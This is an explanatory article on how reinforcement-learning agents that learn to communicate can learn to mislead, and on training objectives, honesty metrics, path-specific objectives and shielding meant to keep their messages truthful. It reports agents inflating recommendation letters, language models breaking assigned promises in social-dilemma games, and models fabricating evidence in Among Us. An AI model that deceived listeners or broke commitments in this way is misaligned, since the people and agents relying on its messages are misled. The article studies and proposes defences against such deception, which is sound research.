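# Keeping learned communication truthful: training objectives and mechanisms

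## Why agents that learn to communicate may learn to mislead

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards whatever behaviour earned more. When several such programs, or agents, learn together, designers often let them exchange messages, because one agent may have information that another needs. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) considers a rental platform that suggests daily prices to its hosts. The platform has the demand data, but the host sets the price. If the two prefer slightly different prices, an algorithm that learns only from the platform's earnings has an incentive to skew its suggestions. It can learn to do this without being programmed to and without any concept of a lie. Research on truthful learned communication studies how to design the training, or the rules around it, so that such an agent does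 well by passing on what it knows.

The agent that sends a message is the speaker, and the agent that acts on it is the listener. Economists, who worked on the problem well before machine learning researchers did, call them the sender and the receiver.

### Where a learned message gets its meaning

*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual set-up. The agents are neural networks that start with random settings, and the channel carries a handful of arbitrary symbols. In each round, the speaker observes something and sends a symbol, and the listener sees it and picks an action. Both agents then receive their rewards and update their settings. An agent's policy is its rule for turning what it sees into a probability for each possible action. The most common update, the policy gradient, makes actions that preceded high reward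 more probable. Sending a symbol is one of the speaker's actions, so training also makes symbols that preceded high reward more probable.

Most of this work uses cheap talk, meaning messages that carry no penalty for sending, are not binding, and cannot be checked when they arrive. Lowe and colleagues define the term by the first condition alone, but the other two matter at least as much for honesty.

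Before training, the agents' symbols have no meaning. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) demonstrates this with a game in which one agent, Alice, sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog and can switch on a light bulb. Her partner, Bob, has to work out from the bulb which animal it is. The paper trained ten pairs separately, then matched Alices with Bobs from other runs. About half of the mixed pairs scored +10 and the rest scored −10, because "on" had come to mean a dog in some runs and a cat in others. Nothing in the game favoured either code.

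So a learned symbol has whatever meaning its history of use has given it, and no dictionary stands behind it. Misleading someone in such a code cannot consist of picking the wrong word. It consists of sending a symbol on occasions when the listener's learned response to that symbol is a mistake. If the speaker does this often enough the listener relearns its response, and the symbol no longer means what it did. (This makes "truthful" harder to define than it looks, which is the next section's problem.)

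### The recommendation-letter game

In *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2023) trained agents on a small game from the economics of persuasion. The game shows, with numbers, how agents that learn to communicate may learn to mislead.

A professor writes letters about students, and an employer reads each letter and decides whether to hire. One student in three is strong and the rest are weak. Both sides know these odds, but only the professor knows which students are strong. The employer gets 1 for hiring a strong student, −1 for hiring a weak one, and 0 for not hiring. The professor gets 1 for every hire, strong or weak. The professor can send one of two letters. In a trained system these would be symbols with no preset meaning, and in Lin and colleagues' runs the symbol that marked strong students varied with the random seed, but calling one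 of them praise makes the example easier to follow.

Without letters, the employer does best by hiring nobody, which leaves both sides with 0. Hiring everyone would gain 1/3 from the strong students and lose 2/3 on the weak ones, a net loss of 1/3 per student. Honest letters make both sides better off, because the employer then hires exactly the strong students and each side averages 1/3 per student.

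It doesn't last, though. Suppose the employer trusts the letters and hires every student the professor praises. If the professor praises all the strong students and a share q of the weak ones, the professor earns 1/3 + (2/3)q per student and the employer earns 1/3 − (2/3)q.

| Share of weak students praised (q) | Chance that a praised student is strong | Professor's payoff per student | Employer's payoff per student |
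|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (honest letters) | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 3/4 | 2/5 | 5/6 | −1/6 |
| 1 (praise for everyone) | 1/3 | 1 | −1/3 |

### Training with no safeguard

If the agents start in the top row, the professor will sooner or later praise a weak student, because a learning agent keeps some randomness in its behaviour. The employer hires the student, and the professor gets a reward of 1 instead of the 0 an honest letter would have earned. The update then makes praise for weak students slightly more likely. Each repeat does the same, and nothing counteracts it, because the professor's reward doesn't depend on the student's quality.

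The professor therefore moves down the table, praising more of the weak students. This shrinks the employer's payoff, which reaches zero when half of the weak students get praise. Beyond that point the employer would do better to ignore the letters, and when every student gets praise, it loses 1/3 per student by trusting them. Hiring after praise now yields less than not hiring, so the employer learns to do it less and less. The professor's payoff falls too, but because neither letter gets a student hired any more, its updates give no indication that honesty would have helped, and both payoffs end at 0.

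The professor would do very well if it stopped just short of one half, where the employer still has a reason to hire. It doesn't stop there because its update counts only what a letter earns against the employer's present behaviour. The harm from one more undeserved letter comes later, through the employer's learning, and the professor's gradient leaves it out. Garrido-Merchán (2026) makes the general point in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that treating the other agent as a fixed part of the environment is correct only when that agent is not learning too.

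As predicted, when Lin and colleagues trained both agents with a standard policy-gradient method, the pair settled on the outcome that is worst for both. The plotted results are averages over at least 15 random seeds, including those that failed. A variant in which the professor's update also took account of how the employer currently responds to each letter led to the same outcome.

Their explanation differs somewhat from the one above. With random initial settings, early letters carry almost no information, so the employer can learn to distrust them before any honest code has formed, and the professor never misleads anyone. The employer has to trust the letters at first for the professor to gain by inflating them, and only then does the employer learn to ignore them. This initial trust can arise when designers first train two agents together on a shared goal and then let the speaker pursue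 its own. That case seems more worrying for a deployed system, because the speaker can mislead the listener until the listener stops trusting it.

### Why neither side can leave alone

An equilibrium is a state in which no agent can gain by changing only its own behaviour. Training reached an uninformative equilibrium, in which the messages carry no information and the listener ignores them. Economists call this babbling, and *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information* (2025) notes that every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium.

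If only the professor becomes honest, the employer still ignores the letters, so the professor still gets 0 and the update gives it no reason to stay honest. If only the employer changes and starts to act on praise, the letters are still uninformative, so each hire is a random draw from the original pool and loses 1/3 on average, and the employer soon stops. Small shifts toward honesty don't change the employer's best action either, because praise is worth acting on only when the professor is at least twice as likely to praise a strong student as a weak one.

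Even if both sides switched to honest letters at the same moment, they would be back in the top row of the table, where the professor could raise its payoff from 1/3 to 1. A rule is incentive compatible when a self-interested agent does best under it by reporting what it believes. The unmodified game is not incentive compatible, because the professor does better by misreporting every weak student.

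The employer never hires in any equilibrium of the one-off game. If one letter led to more hiring than the other, the professor would send it for every student. The employer would then learn nothing from it and would refuse to hire, because only one student in three is strong. All letters in use must therefore give the student the same chance of being hired. That chance must be zero, because hiring makes sense only if the student is at least as likely to be strong as weak, and this can't be true after every letter when two thirds of the students are weak. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) uses the first half of this argument in a model of conflict where every type of sender, good or bad, wants more cooperation from the receiver. Talk conveys no information in that model, and further rounds of talk don't change the result.

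*Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020) studies speakers who, like the professor, have preferences that do not depend on the facts. Cheap talk can help such a speaker where a plot of the speaker's payoff against the listener's belief has a dip, meaning that the speaker would be better off if the belief moved in either direction. At most, cheap talk can fill in the dip, which produces a curve called the quasiconcave envelope. The professor's payoff is 0 while the employer thinks a strong student is less likely than a weak one, and 1 from even odds upwards. This plot is a single step with no dip, so at the actual odds of one in three the professor's payoff is 0 and no choice of wording can raise it.

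### When interests conflict only in part

The letter game is a harsh case. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) is the classical treatment of milder ones. In the version that later work mostly uses, the fact is a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The listener wants to choose an action equal to the number, and the speaker wants the action to be higher by a fixed amount, called the bias.

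With a bias of 0.1, exact reports are not an equilibrium, because a speaker who saw 0.5 would report 0.6. An equilibrium with two coarse messages does exist. The listener picks 0.15 after hearing "below 0.3" and 0.65 after hearing "above 0.3". A speaker who sees exactly 0.3 wants the listener to pick 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both actions, so it is indifferent between the messages. Speakers who see a lower value prefer the low message, and those who see a higher value prefer the high one. Crawford and Sobel showed that equilibrium messages always take this form, revealing only which interval the fact lies in. In this version, even a two-message equilibrium is impossible when the bias is 0.25 or more.

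Messages stay roughly honest here because a speaker who sees a low number wants the listener to think it is somewhat higher, but not very high. The professor needn't worry about exaggerating too much, since a hire is always good.

Learning agents also do better in this milder game. In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2023) let two simple reinforcement learners play it for up to ten million rounds. The learners converged to equilibrium play, and their messages were less informative when the bias was larger. At intermediate biases, the messages carried about as much information as the best or second-best equilibrium allows.

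Calvano and colleagues got a stranger result with a learning speaker and a listener that always responds optimally to the speaker's current policy. Once the bias exceeded a small threshold, the speaker's policy never settled. For numbers below a cutoff, the speaker kept learning to send the message that had marked a higher number, the listener discounted accordingly, and the messages' meanings kept cycling. The messages still stayed informative, and in simulations at biases of 0.1 and 0.2 both sides got higher payoffs than in the best Crawford–Sobel equilibrium. The two studies differ in how the listener adapts and in whether the speaker's experimentation ever dies out, which may explain why only one found convergence. Assuming that the listener knows the speaker's policy at every step is generous, and Calvano and colleagues suspect that with a slower listener the cycle could collapse into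 babbling.

In an older, less encouraging experiment, *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) trained agents to divide items between them. Cheap talk helped prosocial agents, which value their partner's reward as well as their own, but not self-interested ones. How badly communication fails thus depends a good deal on the payoffs, so a designer should work out which kind of game the agents are in before choosing a remedy.

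### What a designer can change

The most direct approach is to change what earns the speaker its reward. Lin and colleagues also ran the letter game with DIAL, a method that passes the listener's learning signal back into the speaker's network and ignores the speaker's own reward. The professor then learned to write honest letters, and each agent earned 1/3. This solves the problem when one designer owns both agents. When the professor works for someone else, a designer must instead add or subtract rewards until accurate reports earn more reward than flattering ones.

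Another choice is which claims to check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) divides most earlier theory into models of cheap talk and models with verifiable claims, in which a speaker can keep quiet but cannot lie. The difference also appears in training, where Cao and colleagues' self-interested negotiators learned to negotiate fairly once their channel was verifiable and binding. In the letter game, a false letter gains the professor exactly 1, so a check only has to outweigh that gain.

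The length of the relationship matters because an employer can hold past letters against a professor only if the two meet again. An employer that expects future letters can even reject students it would profit from hiring, as Lin and colleagues point out, in the hope of forcing the professor to be more honest later.

Finally, a designer can bind the speaker in advance to a policy that the listener knows. The professor would benefit from this, because a binding promise of complete honesty would raise its payoff from 0 to 1/3, and a promise that allowed some undeserved praise would raise it further.

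## Deciding what counts as truthful and measuring it

Designers need to define a truthful message before they can reward one. There are at least three possible definitions: the message matches the facts, it matches what the speaker believes, or it leaves the listener with a true belief. Enforcing one of these doesn't guarantee the others.

### Three standards

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) defines two standards for the speaker. An answer is truthful if it gives the actual value of whatever the question is about, and honest if it gives the value the speaker thinks most probable given its observations. A professor who is only 51% sure that a student is strong is therefore honest in writing "strong" without qualification.

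In the letter game the professor sees each student's quality, so a letter is truthful exactly when it is honest. This no longer holds once the professor can be wrong. Suppose for now that the letters are in ordinary English, that the professor judges students by an exam that sometimes misleads, and that the employer believes the letters.

| Case | True? | Honest? | Does the employer end up right about the student? |
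|---|---|---|---|
| The professor mistakes a weak student for a strong one and says "strong" | No | Yes | No |
| The professor thinks a student weak, writes "strong" anyway, and the student is in fact strong | Yes | No | Yes |
| The professor knows that a student is weak and writes "came top of the class", in a class of one | Yes | Yes | No |
| The professor knows that a student is strong and invents a prize to prove it | No | No | Yes |

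The class of one is awkward for any method that checks statements one at a time, because the statement passes every check and the employer still hires the wrong person. The invented prize is awkward for any method that looks only at what the listener ends up believing. (Language models trained on the deduction game Among Us have fabricated evidence too.)

Degrees of belief add a further complication. Suppose praise means "strong", and the professor praises every strong student and a quarter of the weak ones. A third of the praise is then false, but an employer who knows this policy correctly expects two thirds of the praised students to be strong. Its beliefs are calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match the frequencies. Lin and colleagues make the same calculation for a professor who lies about just under half of the weak students, and the employer's beliefs are calibrated there too.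 But calibration is a weak requirement. If the professor praises everybody, the employer stays at its original estimate of one in three, which is also perfectly calibrated. A designer who cares about the listener's beliefs must also require that messages move those beliefs closer to the truth.

The choice of standard depends partly on what the designer can observe. Truthfulness is the easiest to check when the facts come out later, but a speaker with incomplete information can't always meet that standard. A speaker can always be honest, as Friedl and colleagues point out, but a neural network's beliefs may be as hidden from its developers as the facts are, in which case a reward can't depend on them directly. Developers can reward true answers instead, although Friedl and colleagues prove in the same paper that this doesn't guarantee an honest agent.

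### Scoring a code with no dictionary

Invented symbols have no fixed meaning for the facts to contradict, so none of this applies directly to them. A designer can instead measure whether the speaker's use of symbols changes with the situation.

Lin and colleagues measure honesty as the absolute difference between the probability that the professor sends signal 1 for a strong student and the probability that the professor sends it for a weak one. If signal 1 means praise, a professor who praises every strong student and no weak ones scores |1 − 0| = 1. A professor who flips a coin for every student scores |1/2 − 1/2| = 0, and one who praises everyone scores |1 − 1| = 0. Because the measure uses the absolute value, a professor who always sends signal 0 for strong students and signal 1 for weak ones also scores 1.

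Flattery and noise get the same score because the employer learns nothing from either. "Honesty" is therefore slightly too strong a name for the score, which measures how informative the letters are. Informativeness coincides with honesty only if the listener interprets the code the way the speaker uses it.

In the same experiments, the training method penalized the professor whenever acting on the letters failed to benefit an employer by at least a set margin. The honesty score rose with the weight of the penalty and the size of the margin, but stopped rising once the weight passed 3.75 or the margin passed 0.15. By that point the professor was already very honest.

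Lin and colleagues could read the two chances off the professor's network. Someone who sees only the letters has to estimate them, and taking the absolute value of their difference then biases the score upwards. With 50 strong and 50 weak students, a coin-flipping professor scores about 0.08 on average, so a small positive score should be compared with what random letters would produce.

### Codes with many symbols

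The honesty measure requires two kinds of student and two symbols. *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication*, by Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues (2024), offers a test for larger codes, called semantic consistency. A code is semantically consistent if the average squared distance between two random inputs that the speaker describes with the same message is smaller than that between two inputs picked at random from all inputs. Equivalently, the average variance among inputs that share a message must be lower than the variance among all inputs.

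In the letter game, a strong student counts as 1 and a weak one as 0, so the overall variance is 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9. If the professor praises all strong students and half of the weak ones, two thirds of the students are praised. Half of those are strong, so the variance among them is 1/4. The unpraised students are all weak, so their variance is 0. The average variance, weighted by group size, is 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/6, or three quarters of the original 2/9. The table gives this fraction for several policies, along with the honesty score and what the letters are worth to an employer who knows the policy.

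| Professor's policy | Honesty score | Variance left, as a share of the total | Worth to the employer, per student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest letters, in either code | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Praise for all strong and 1/4 of weak students | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Praise for 1/2 of strong and no weak students | 1/2 | 3/5 | 1/6 |
| Praise for all strong and 1/2 of weak students | 1/2 | 3/4 | 0 |
| Praise for all strong and 3/4 of weak students | 1/4 | 9/10 | 0 |
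| Praise for everyone, or a coin flip | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The test counts any share below 1 as consistent, so the professor who praises three quarters of the weak students passes, even though the employer should ignore those letters. This makes the test lax, and the share itself is more informative than a pass or fail. Two policies also tie on the honesty score, at 1/2, although the employer profits from one and gets nothing from the other. The score gives equal weight to missing a strong student and praising a weak one, even though there are twice as many weak students.

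Ben Zion and colleagues use the test to compare two common training tasks. In reconstruction, the listener rebuilds the input from the message, and the loss is the squared distance between its attempt and the original. The listener's best reply to a message is the average of all the inputs that share it, which leaves a loss equal to the variance among them. Minimising the loss therefore groups similar inputs under the same message. The researchers prove that every optimal code for this task is semantically consistent, as long as the speaker can learn at least one consistent code and nothing restricts the listener's replies.

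In a discrimination task, the listener sees the message and a set of candidates, and has to pick the one that the speaker saw. With only one wrong candidate, the listener has to guess only when both candidates would have produced the same message. Its accuracy therefore depends only on how often this happens, which is least when the speaker uses every message equally often. A speaker that assigned equal numbers of inputs to each message at random would do as well as one that grouped them by content, provided the listener knew which inputs went with which message.

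The experiments partly support this. On pictures of coloured shapes, agents trained on discrimination found the target among 41 candidates 62% of the time, compared with 32% for those trained on reconstruction. But the discrimination agents' code was less meaningful, with variance within messages 18% lower than under a random reshuffling, compared with 48% lower for reconstruction. That code still carried some meaning, so the theorem describes what can happen rather than what training usually does. The test also assumes that distance between inputs tracks difference in meaning, which is doubtful for raw images.

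All of these tasks are cooperative, so they show whether a code has stable meanings but not whether a speaker abuses them. Stable meanings still give a designer a baseline for later behaviour. If two agents first learn a code while pursuing a shared goal, the designer can record how the speaker uses each symbol, then count departures from that record once the speaker pursues its own reward.

### Messages that nobody uses

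Each of these scores measures only the speaker's behaviour. Lowe and colleagues distinguish positive signalling, where messages correlate with what the speaker sees or does, from positive listening, where messages change what the listener does. In their experiments, positive signalling appeared even without positive listening.

Lowe and colleagues found that an agent's messages can predict its next action even when its partner can learn nothing from them. They trained pairs of agents on small games in which both agents pick an action and the payoffs change at random every round. The agents could exchange messages before acting. One agent's messages came to predict its own next action, as if it were announcing its plans. The mutual information, which measures how much the messages revealed about that action, averaged 0.20 in the smallest games. It still averaged 0.20 when they trained new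 agents that each received a random symbol in place of the one their partner had sent.

This happened because each agent used the same internal layers to choose actions and messages. Those layers had learned to separate situations by the action each one required, so the messages also ended up separating situations this way, by accident. With separate networks for actions and messages, the figure fell to 0.03.

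Detecting whether an agent listens to messages requires intervening on them. Lowe and colleagues hold the situation fixed, swap in each possible message, and measure how far the listener's choice of action shifts. In 89% of the smallest games and nearly all of the largest, this measure was within 2% of the value it takes when the message has no effect. Switching the channel off and checking whether reward falls is an unreliable test, because a network can fail on unfamiliar input even when the missing messages carried no information.

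In the letter game, the employer sees nothing except the letter, so the intervention comes down to one difference, the chance of hiring after signal 1 minus the chance of hiring after signal 0. It combines neatly with the speaker's side. Leave out the absolute value, and

(signal 1 for strong − signal 1 for weak) × (hire after 1 − hire after 0) = hire if strong − hire if weak

where each term is a chance. An honest professor facing an employer who ignores letters gets 1 × 0 = 0. If the employer learned the opposite code from some other professor, the product is 1 × (−1) = −1, and it hires exactly the weak students. Both agents would look perfect if one scored them separately and ignored the signs. Of the measures so far, this product comes closest to the standard of a correctly informed listener, and it costs only a few extra test runs.

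### Computing the gain from lying

These measures need trained agents, but a designer can also calculate before training whether an agent would gain by lying. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* for games in which all players announce an action and then privately choose one. A player's deception incentive is the highest payoff it could get from any action, minus its payoff from the action it announced, assuming that everyone else keeps their word. If the difference is above zero, the player gains by breaking its announcement.

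One of their examples has three fishermen sharing a lake. Each may catch up to five fish, but if the total exceeds nine, the lake collapses and nobody gets anything. One fisherman announces a catch of 2, and the others announce 4 each. If all keep their word, the total is 10 and everyone gets 0. If the first fisherman takes only 1, the total is 9 and he earns 1, so his deception incentive is 1. Breaking his word also helps the other two, who earn 4 each instead of 0. The deception incentive measures only what the deceiver gains, so a designer has to check separately whether the deception harms anyone.

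The same subtraction works for letters. Suppose the professor announces that it will praise only strong students, and the employer believes it. The professor's incentive to break that promise is 0 for a strong student and 1 for a weak one, which averages 2/3 per student. Any remedy has to cancel the incentive case by case, because a bonus for praising strong students wouldn't reduce the incentive to praise weak ones.

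If a game is too large to enumerate, a designer could freeze a trusting listener, train a speaker against it, and compare the speaker's reward with that of an honest speaker. The result would understate the incentive to lie if training missed the best lie. Either way, the calculation covers only a single encounter and leaves out any loss of trust the lie causes.

### How often language models break assigned promises

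Shi and colleagues then tested whether language models act on the incentive. They used the fishing game and five others, with groups of three to five players. In the first of the five, everyone suffers unless somebody volunteers to take a loss. In the others, diners split a bill equally, people decide whether to go to a bar that is pleasant only when less than half full, players contribute to a public fund, and the team member who makes the least effort determines everyone's reward. For every combination of announcements, the experimenters asked the model for its action five times and used its most frequent answer as its choice.

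On average, the nine models broke their announced promises in 56.6% of scenarios. An automated judge, GPT-5.1, rated the reasoning the models gave for 20,428 broken promises. The last column below adds up these ratings across group sizes.

| Model | Announcements broken | Broken promises where the reasoning never mentions the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68% | 39% |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 83% |
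| GPT-5 | 64% | 45% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 59% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57% | 26% |
| Qwen3-235B | 57% | 19% |
| GPT-5-nano | 56% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 54% | 47% |
| Qwen3-30B | 29% | 59% |

The headline rate depends heavily on the games. In the public fund game, GPT-5 broke 83% of its promises. A player always earns more in that game by contributing nothing, and one promise in six was to contribute nothing, so a player that broke every promise to contribute and kept the rest would break five sixths of its promises, or 83%. Qwen3-30B kept all its promises in the same game. The models broke promises 73% of the time when doing so would benefit them without harming the group, and 38% of the time when they would gain at the group's expense.

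These figures need care as evidence about lying, because the experimenters assigned the promises and the prompt told each model that its goal was to maximise its payout. A model that didn't choose its announcement had no intention to misreport when it went out, so the experiment tests whether models act as announced, not whether they are honest. The reasoning is also only what the models wrote down, and some companies filter it. In one of the paper's examples, Qwen3-30B argues for keeping its promise to catch no fish, but its recorded action is to catch five, which suggests that at least some of the broken promises are noise.

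## Removing the speaker's gain from changing the listener's mind

Undeserved praise benefits the professor only because it changes what the employer does. If the professor's training reward excluded that effect and included only the letter's other consequences, the professor would gain nothing by lying. To design such a reward, a designer has to know which effects of a message occur through the listener and calculate the speaker's reward without them. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) gave a general method for doing this, which other researchers later tried on deception.

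### Tracing the routes from message to reward

The method starts from a causal influence diagram, a drawing of a decision problem made of points and arrows. One point stands for the agent's decision, another for its reward, and the rest for whatever else matters. An arrow means that one thing directly affects another, and an arrow into a decision means that the agent knows that fact when it decides. From the professor's side, the letter game is a single chain:

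student's quality → letter → hiring decision → professor's reward

No arrow runs straight from quality to reward, because the professor earns 1 for any hire.

An agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if its decision can affect the variable and the variable can affect its reward. *Incentives from a causal perspective* (Everitt, Fox and colleagues) gives the example of Mr Jones, who is deciding whether to water his lawn. He has a control incentive over the grass. He has none over the weather, although he would like to control it, because his sprinkler doesn't affect it.

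To isolate the incentive, they imagine splitting the decision into two copies. One copy affects the world only through the variable in question, and the other has all the remaining effects. The incentive exists if changing the first copy changes the reward. For a professor with a trusting employer, one copy of the letter goes to the employer and the other covers everything else, such as the time spent writing. Changing the employer's copy to praise raises the professor's reward from 0 to 1. Changing the other copy leaves the reward the same, because nothing else in this game affects it.

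*Agent Incentives* (2021) proves that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when the variable lies on a chain of arrows from the decision to the reward, so a designer can look for it before training. But the diagram shows only that the incentive is possible. If the employer has learned to ignore letters, the chain is still there but the professor has nothing to gain from it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) separates the incentive from intention. An incentive depends on whether the best policies would gain or lose from control over the variable, whereas intention concerns why the agent chose its policy.

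This diagram treats the employer as part of the professor's environment. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) extended the diagrams to several agents, each with its own decisions and rewards, because one agent's best policy depends on the others'. The method below leaves out that dependence, which causes problems later.

### The path-specific objective

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt consider cases where part of the world is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. They call this part delicate, and a person's political beliefs are one of their examples. Nobody can say exactly which beliefs a recommendation system should encourage, so they would rather give the system no incentive to influence beliefs at all.

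A path-specific objective does this by scoring each action in an altered world. The action has its normal effects everywhere except on the protected variable, which takes the values it would have had anyway. Write a for the action, ā for a default action, Z(a) for the values the protected variable takes after a, and U for the total reward. Then

ordinary score of a = U(a, Z(a))

path-specific score of a = U(a, Z(ā))

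Both scores assume the agent's later actions follow a given policy. The full definition also subtracts the reward under the default action, U(ā, Z(ā)), but this term is the same for every a, so it doesn't change which action scores best.

A designer still has to decide what the protected variable "would have been anyway". Farquhar and colleagues offer three ways to decide this, and the last column of the table gives the version of each that they used in the recommendation experiment described below.

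| Choice | Value filled in | When it suits | Version in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline policy | What the variable would have become under some trusted policy | The designer can simulate the whole system | Preferences after random recommendations |
| Baseline state | What a fixed rule predicts from the present state | The designer knows how the variable tends to change | Each user's favourite topic becomes slightly more of a favourite at every step |
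| Fixed state | Its present or starting value | The variable changes little by itself | Preferences as they were at the start |

They regard the baseline policy as the most principled choice and the other two as approximations. In all three cases, the filled-in value must not depend, even indirectly, on the action being evaluated, or the speaker could again gain by influencing the variable. If the value comes from the action's actual effect on the variable, the formula reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning.

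### Barging and recommending

In their small demonstration, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way gives a reward of 1 and the short way gives 10, but a person is blocking the short way. The agent can push the person into the river, and an ordinary agent does so to get the 10. A path-specific objective with a fixed state scores every plan as if the person were still on the path. Pushing the person and taking the short way therefore scores 0, so the agent takes the long way for 1.

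If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short way, because the person is now actually in the river. When the researchers made the agent act at random a tenth of the time, it occasionally barged by accident and then deliberately took the short way, which raised its average reward to 1.43. They consider this flexibility desirable in many cases. It is less desirable with messages, since a speaker that had misled someone by accident would be free to benefit from the mistake and would have no reason to correct it.

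They acknowledge that a penalty of 11 for barging would have worked just as well here, but their method is for cases where nobody can specify the penalty.

The recommendation experiment is closer to such a case. Simulated users clicked on articles, became more interested in whatever topics they saw, and used the platform more if they clicked. Twenty neural-network recommenders learned to predict the clicks, and every ten steps the training procedure replaced the worst scorers with copies of the best. A recommender could score higher by making its users more predictable. The path-specific versions calculated the score used for this selection as if users' preferences had taken the baseline values.

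All three versions slowed the drift in preferences by similar amounts, with the baseline policy slowing it marginally more. They lost no meaningful accuracy and added less than 15% to training time. User loyalty, which the researchers had chosen not to protect, changed as much as before. Preferences still drifted even though the path-specific recommenders had no incentive to change them, because users in this simulation come to like what they see. Even random recommendations shifted preferences somewhat, and an accurate recommender shifts them faster because it keeps showing the same topics.

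### Two games about deception

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) applied the method to a speaker and a listener in a war game. The speaker is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the speaker knows which. It chooses to defend or retreat, and the listener sees that choice before deciding whether to attack. The listener wants to attack only if the speaker is weak. The speaker gets a reward of 2 if the listener doesn't attack, and 1 more for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

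With no safeguard, the speaker always defends. The listener attacks only those who retreat, so a weak speaker gets 2 by defending and 1 by retreating. Since nine speakers in ten are strong, the listener still does best to leave defenders alone, so the deception can last.

If we cut the arrow from the speaker's action to the listener's decision and fill in a fixed chance of attack, retreating is worth exactly 1 more than defending to a weak speaker, whatever that chance is. The speaker learns the honest policy of retreating when weak and defending when strong, but only because its private preferences happen to reveal its type. If weak speakers also preferred defending, the same training would produce a speaker that always defends, and the listener would learn nothing from it, because the objective removes a reason to mislead without adding a reason to inform.

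Their other game, a betting game, shows what happens when the speaker has no private preferences. The speaker sees a number, equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2, and sends a signal. The listener then bets on the number. Usually the speaker earns something when the bet is right. One time in ten, at random, it earns more if the listener bets on the next number up (counting 0 as next after 2), and an unrestricted speaker then lies. The listener still does best to trust the signal, because it is right 90% of the time.

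The speaker's reward depends entirely on the listener's bet. When the method removes that dependence, every signal earns the same reward, so the speaker has nothing to learn from and the listener gets no information. The method therefore stops communication altogether here, although it looks like a cure for lying in the war game.

### Why the letter game is like the betting game

The professor's reward also comes entirely through the listener, here the employer. The table below gives this reward for each kind of letter when the employer hires every student who gets praise. The path-specific columns take the hiring decision either from a baseline policy of honest letters or from a fixed state in which the employer hires nobody.

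| Student | Letter | Ordinary reward | Path-specific, honest baseline | Path-specific, nobody hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Praise | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Strong | No praise | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Weak | Praise | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Weak | No praise | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In either path-specific column, praise and no praise score the same for any given student. The honest baseline gives the professor a higher score for strong students, whatever the letter says. The professor's update therefore averages zero, and a professor that starts with random letters keeps writing random letters. Protecting the employer's belief instead of its decision wouldn't help, because both lie on the same chain.

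The path-specific objective can be useful in two ways. If the professor has already learned to write honest letters, perhaps while pursuing a shared goal with the employer, the objective gives it no reason to stop. (An honest code could still decay if another part of training altered it, since nothing would restore it.) Or the designer could add a direct reward for accuracy. With the route through the employer cut, even a tiny reward would favour honest letters, whereas with the route open it would have to outweigh the gain of 1 from lying. But then someone has to judge accuracy, which cutting the route was supposed to avoid.

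### Rejecting deceptive policies instead

Sahbane and colleagues proposed shielding for games like this. A shield leaves the speaker's reward unchanged but checks each policy before the speaker can adopt it. Their shield checks for deception, which they define by how the agents behave. A listener believes a claim if it acts as it would after seeing that the claim was true, and would act differently after seeing that the claim was false. A speaker intends an outcome if it would be content with some other policy, such as the honest one, were the outcome guaranteed anyway. The speaker deceives the listener if it intentionally causes the listener's decision and the listener believes a false claim that the speaker doesn't believe.

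Training starts from a reference policy that the designer knows to be safe. When the speaker finds a policy that earns more, the algorithm tests it in every possible setting of the game and rejects it if it is deceptive in any of them. Otherwise, the new policy becomes the reference. In both games, the shielded speaker ended up with the best honest policy. In the betting game, it kept earning money by telling the listener the right number.

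In the letter game, the shield can use honest letters as the reference and assume an employer who hires any student the professor praises. The shield then rejects any policy that praises a weak student, because the employer would act as if the student were strong, the professor would know the student was weak, and the professor would be praising the student to get them hired. The professor stays honest and each side earns 1/3. This works only if the shield assumes a trusting employer. Sahbane and colleagues fix the listener's policy in advance and justify this by choosing games where lies are too rare to destroy trust. That justification doesn't hold in the letter game, where two thirds of the students are weak. If the designer instead fixed the employer at its uninformative equilibrium, where it never hires, no letter could cause a false belief and the shield would allow any policy.

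The check is exact because it covers every setting, but this makes it infeasible for larger games. The war game has two settings and the betting game has six, but a game with 30 yes-or-no facts has over a billion, and each new candidate policy must be checked against all of them. Sahbane and colleagues suggest testing a random sample of settings instead, which would make larger games feasible but could miss lies the speaker rarely tells. They also don't know whether the procedure reliably finds good safe policies, and it needs a safe policy to start from.

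### What cutting a route cannot do

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt acknowledge that experiments alone cannot determine effects over more than one time step. Suppose that praise gets a student an interview, and that the interview affects both how hard the student prepares and what the employer believes. The designer wants to count the preparation and ignore the belief. To calculate the score, the designer must combine the student's preparation in a world with the interview and the employer's belief in a world without it. No real trial can provide both, because the same student can't both have the interview and not have it. A simulator can, because it can run both worlds with the same chance events. Outside a simulator, the designer has to rely on assumptions that data from the system can't confirm.

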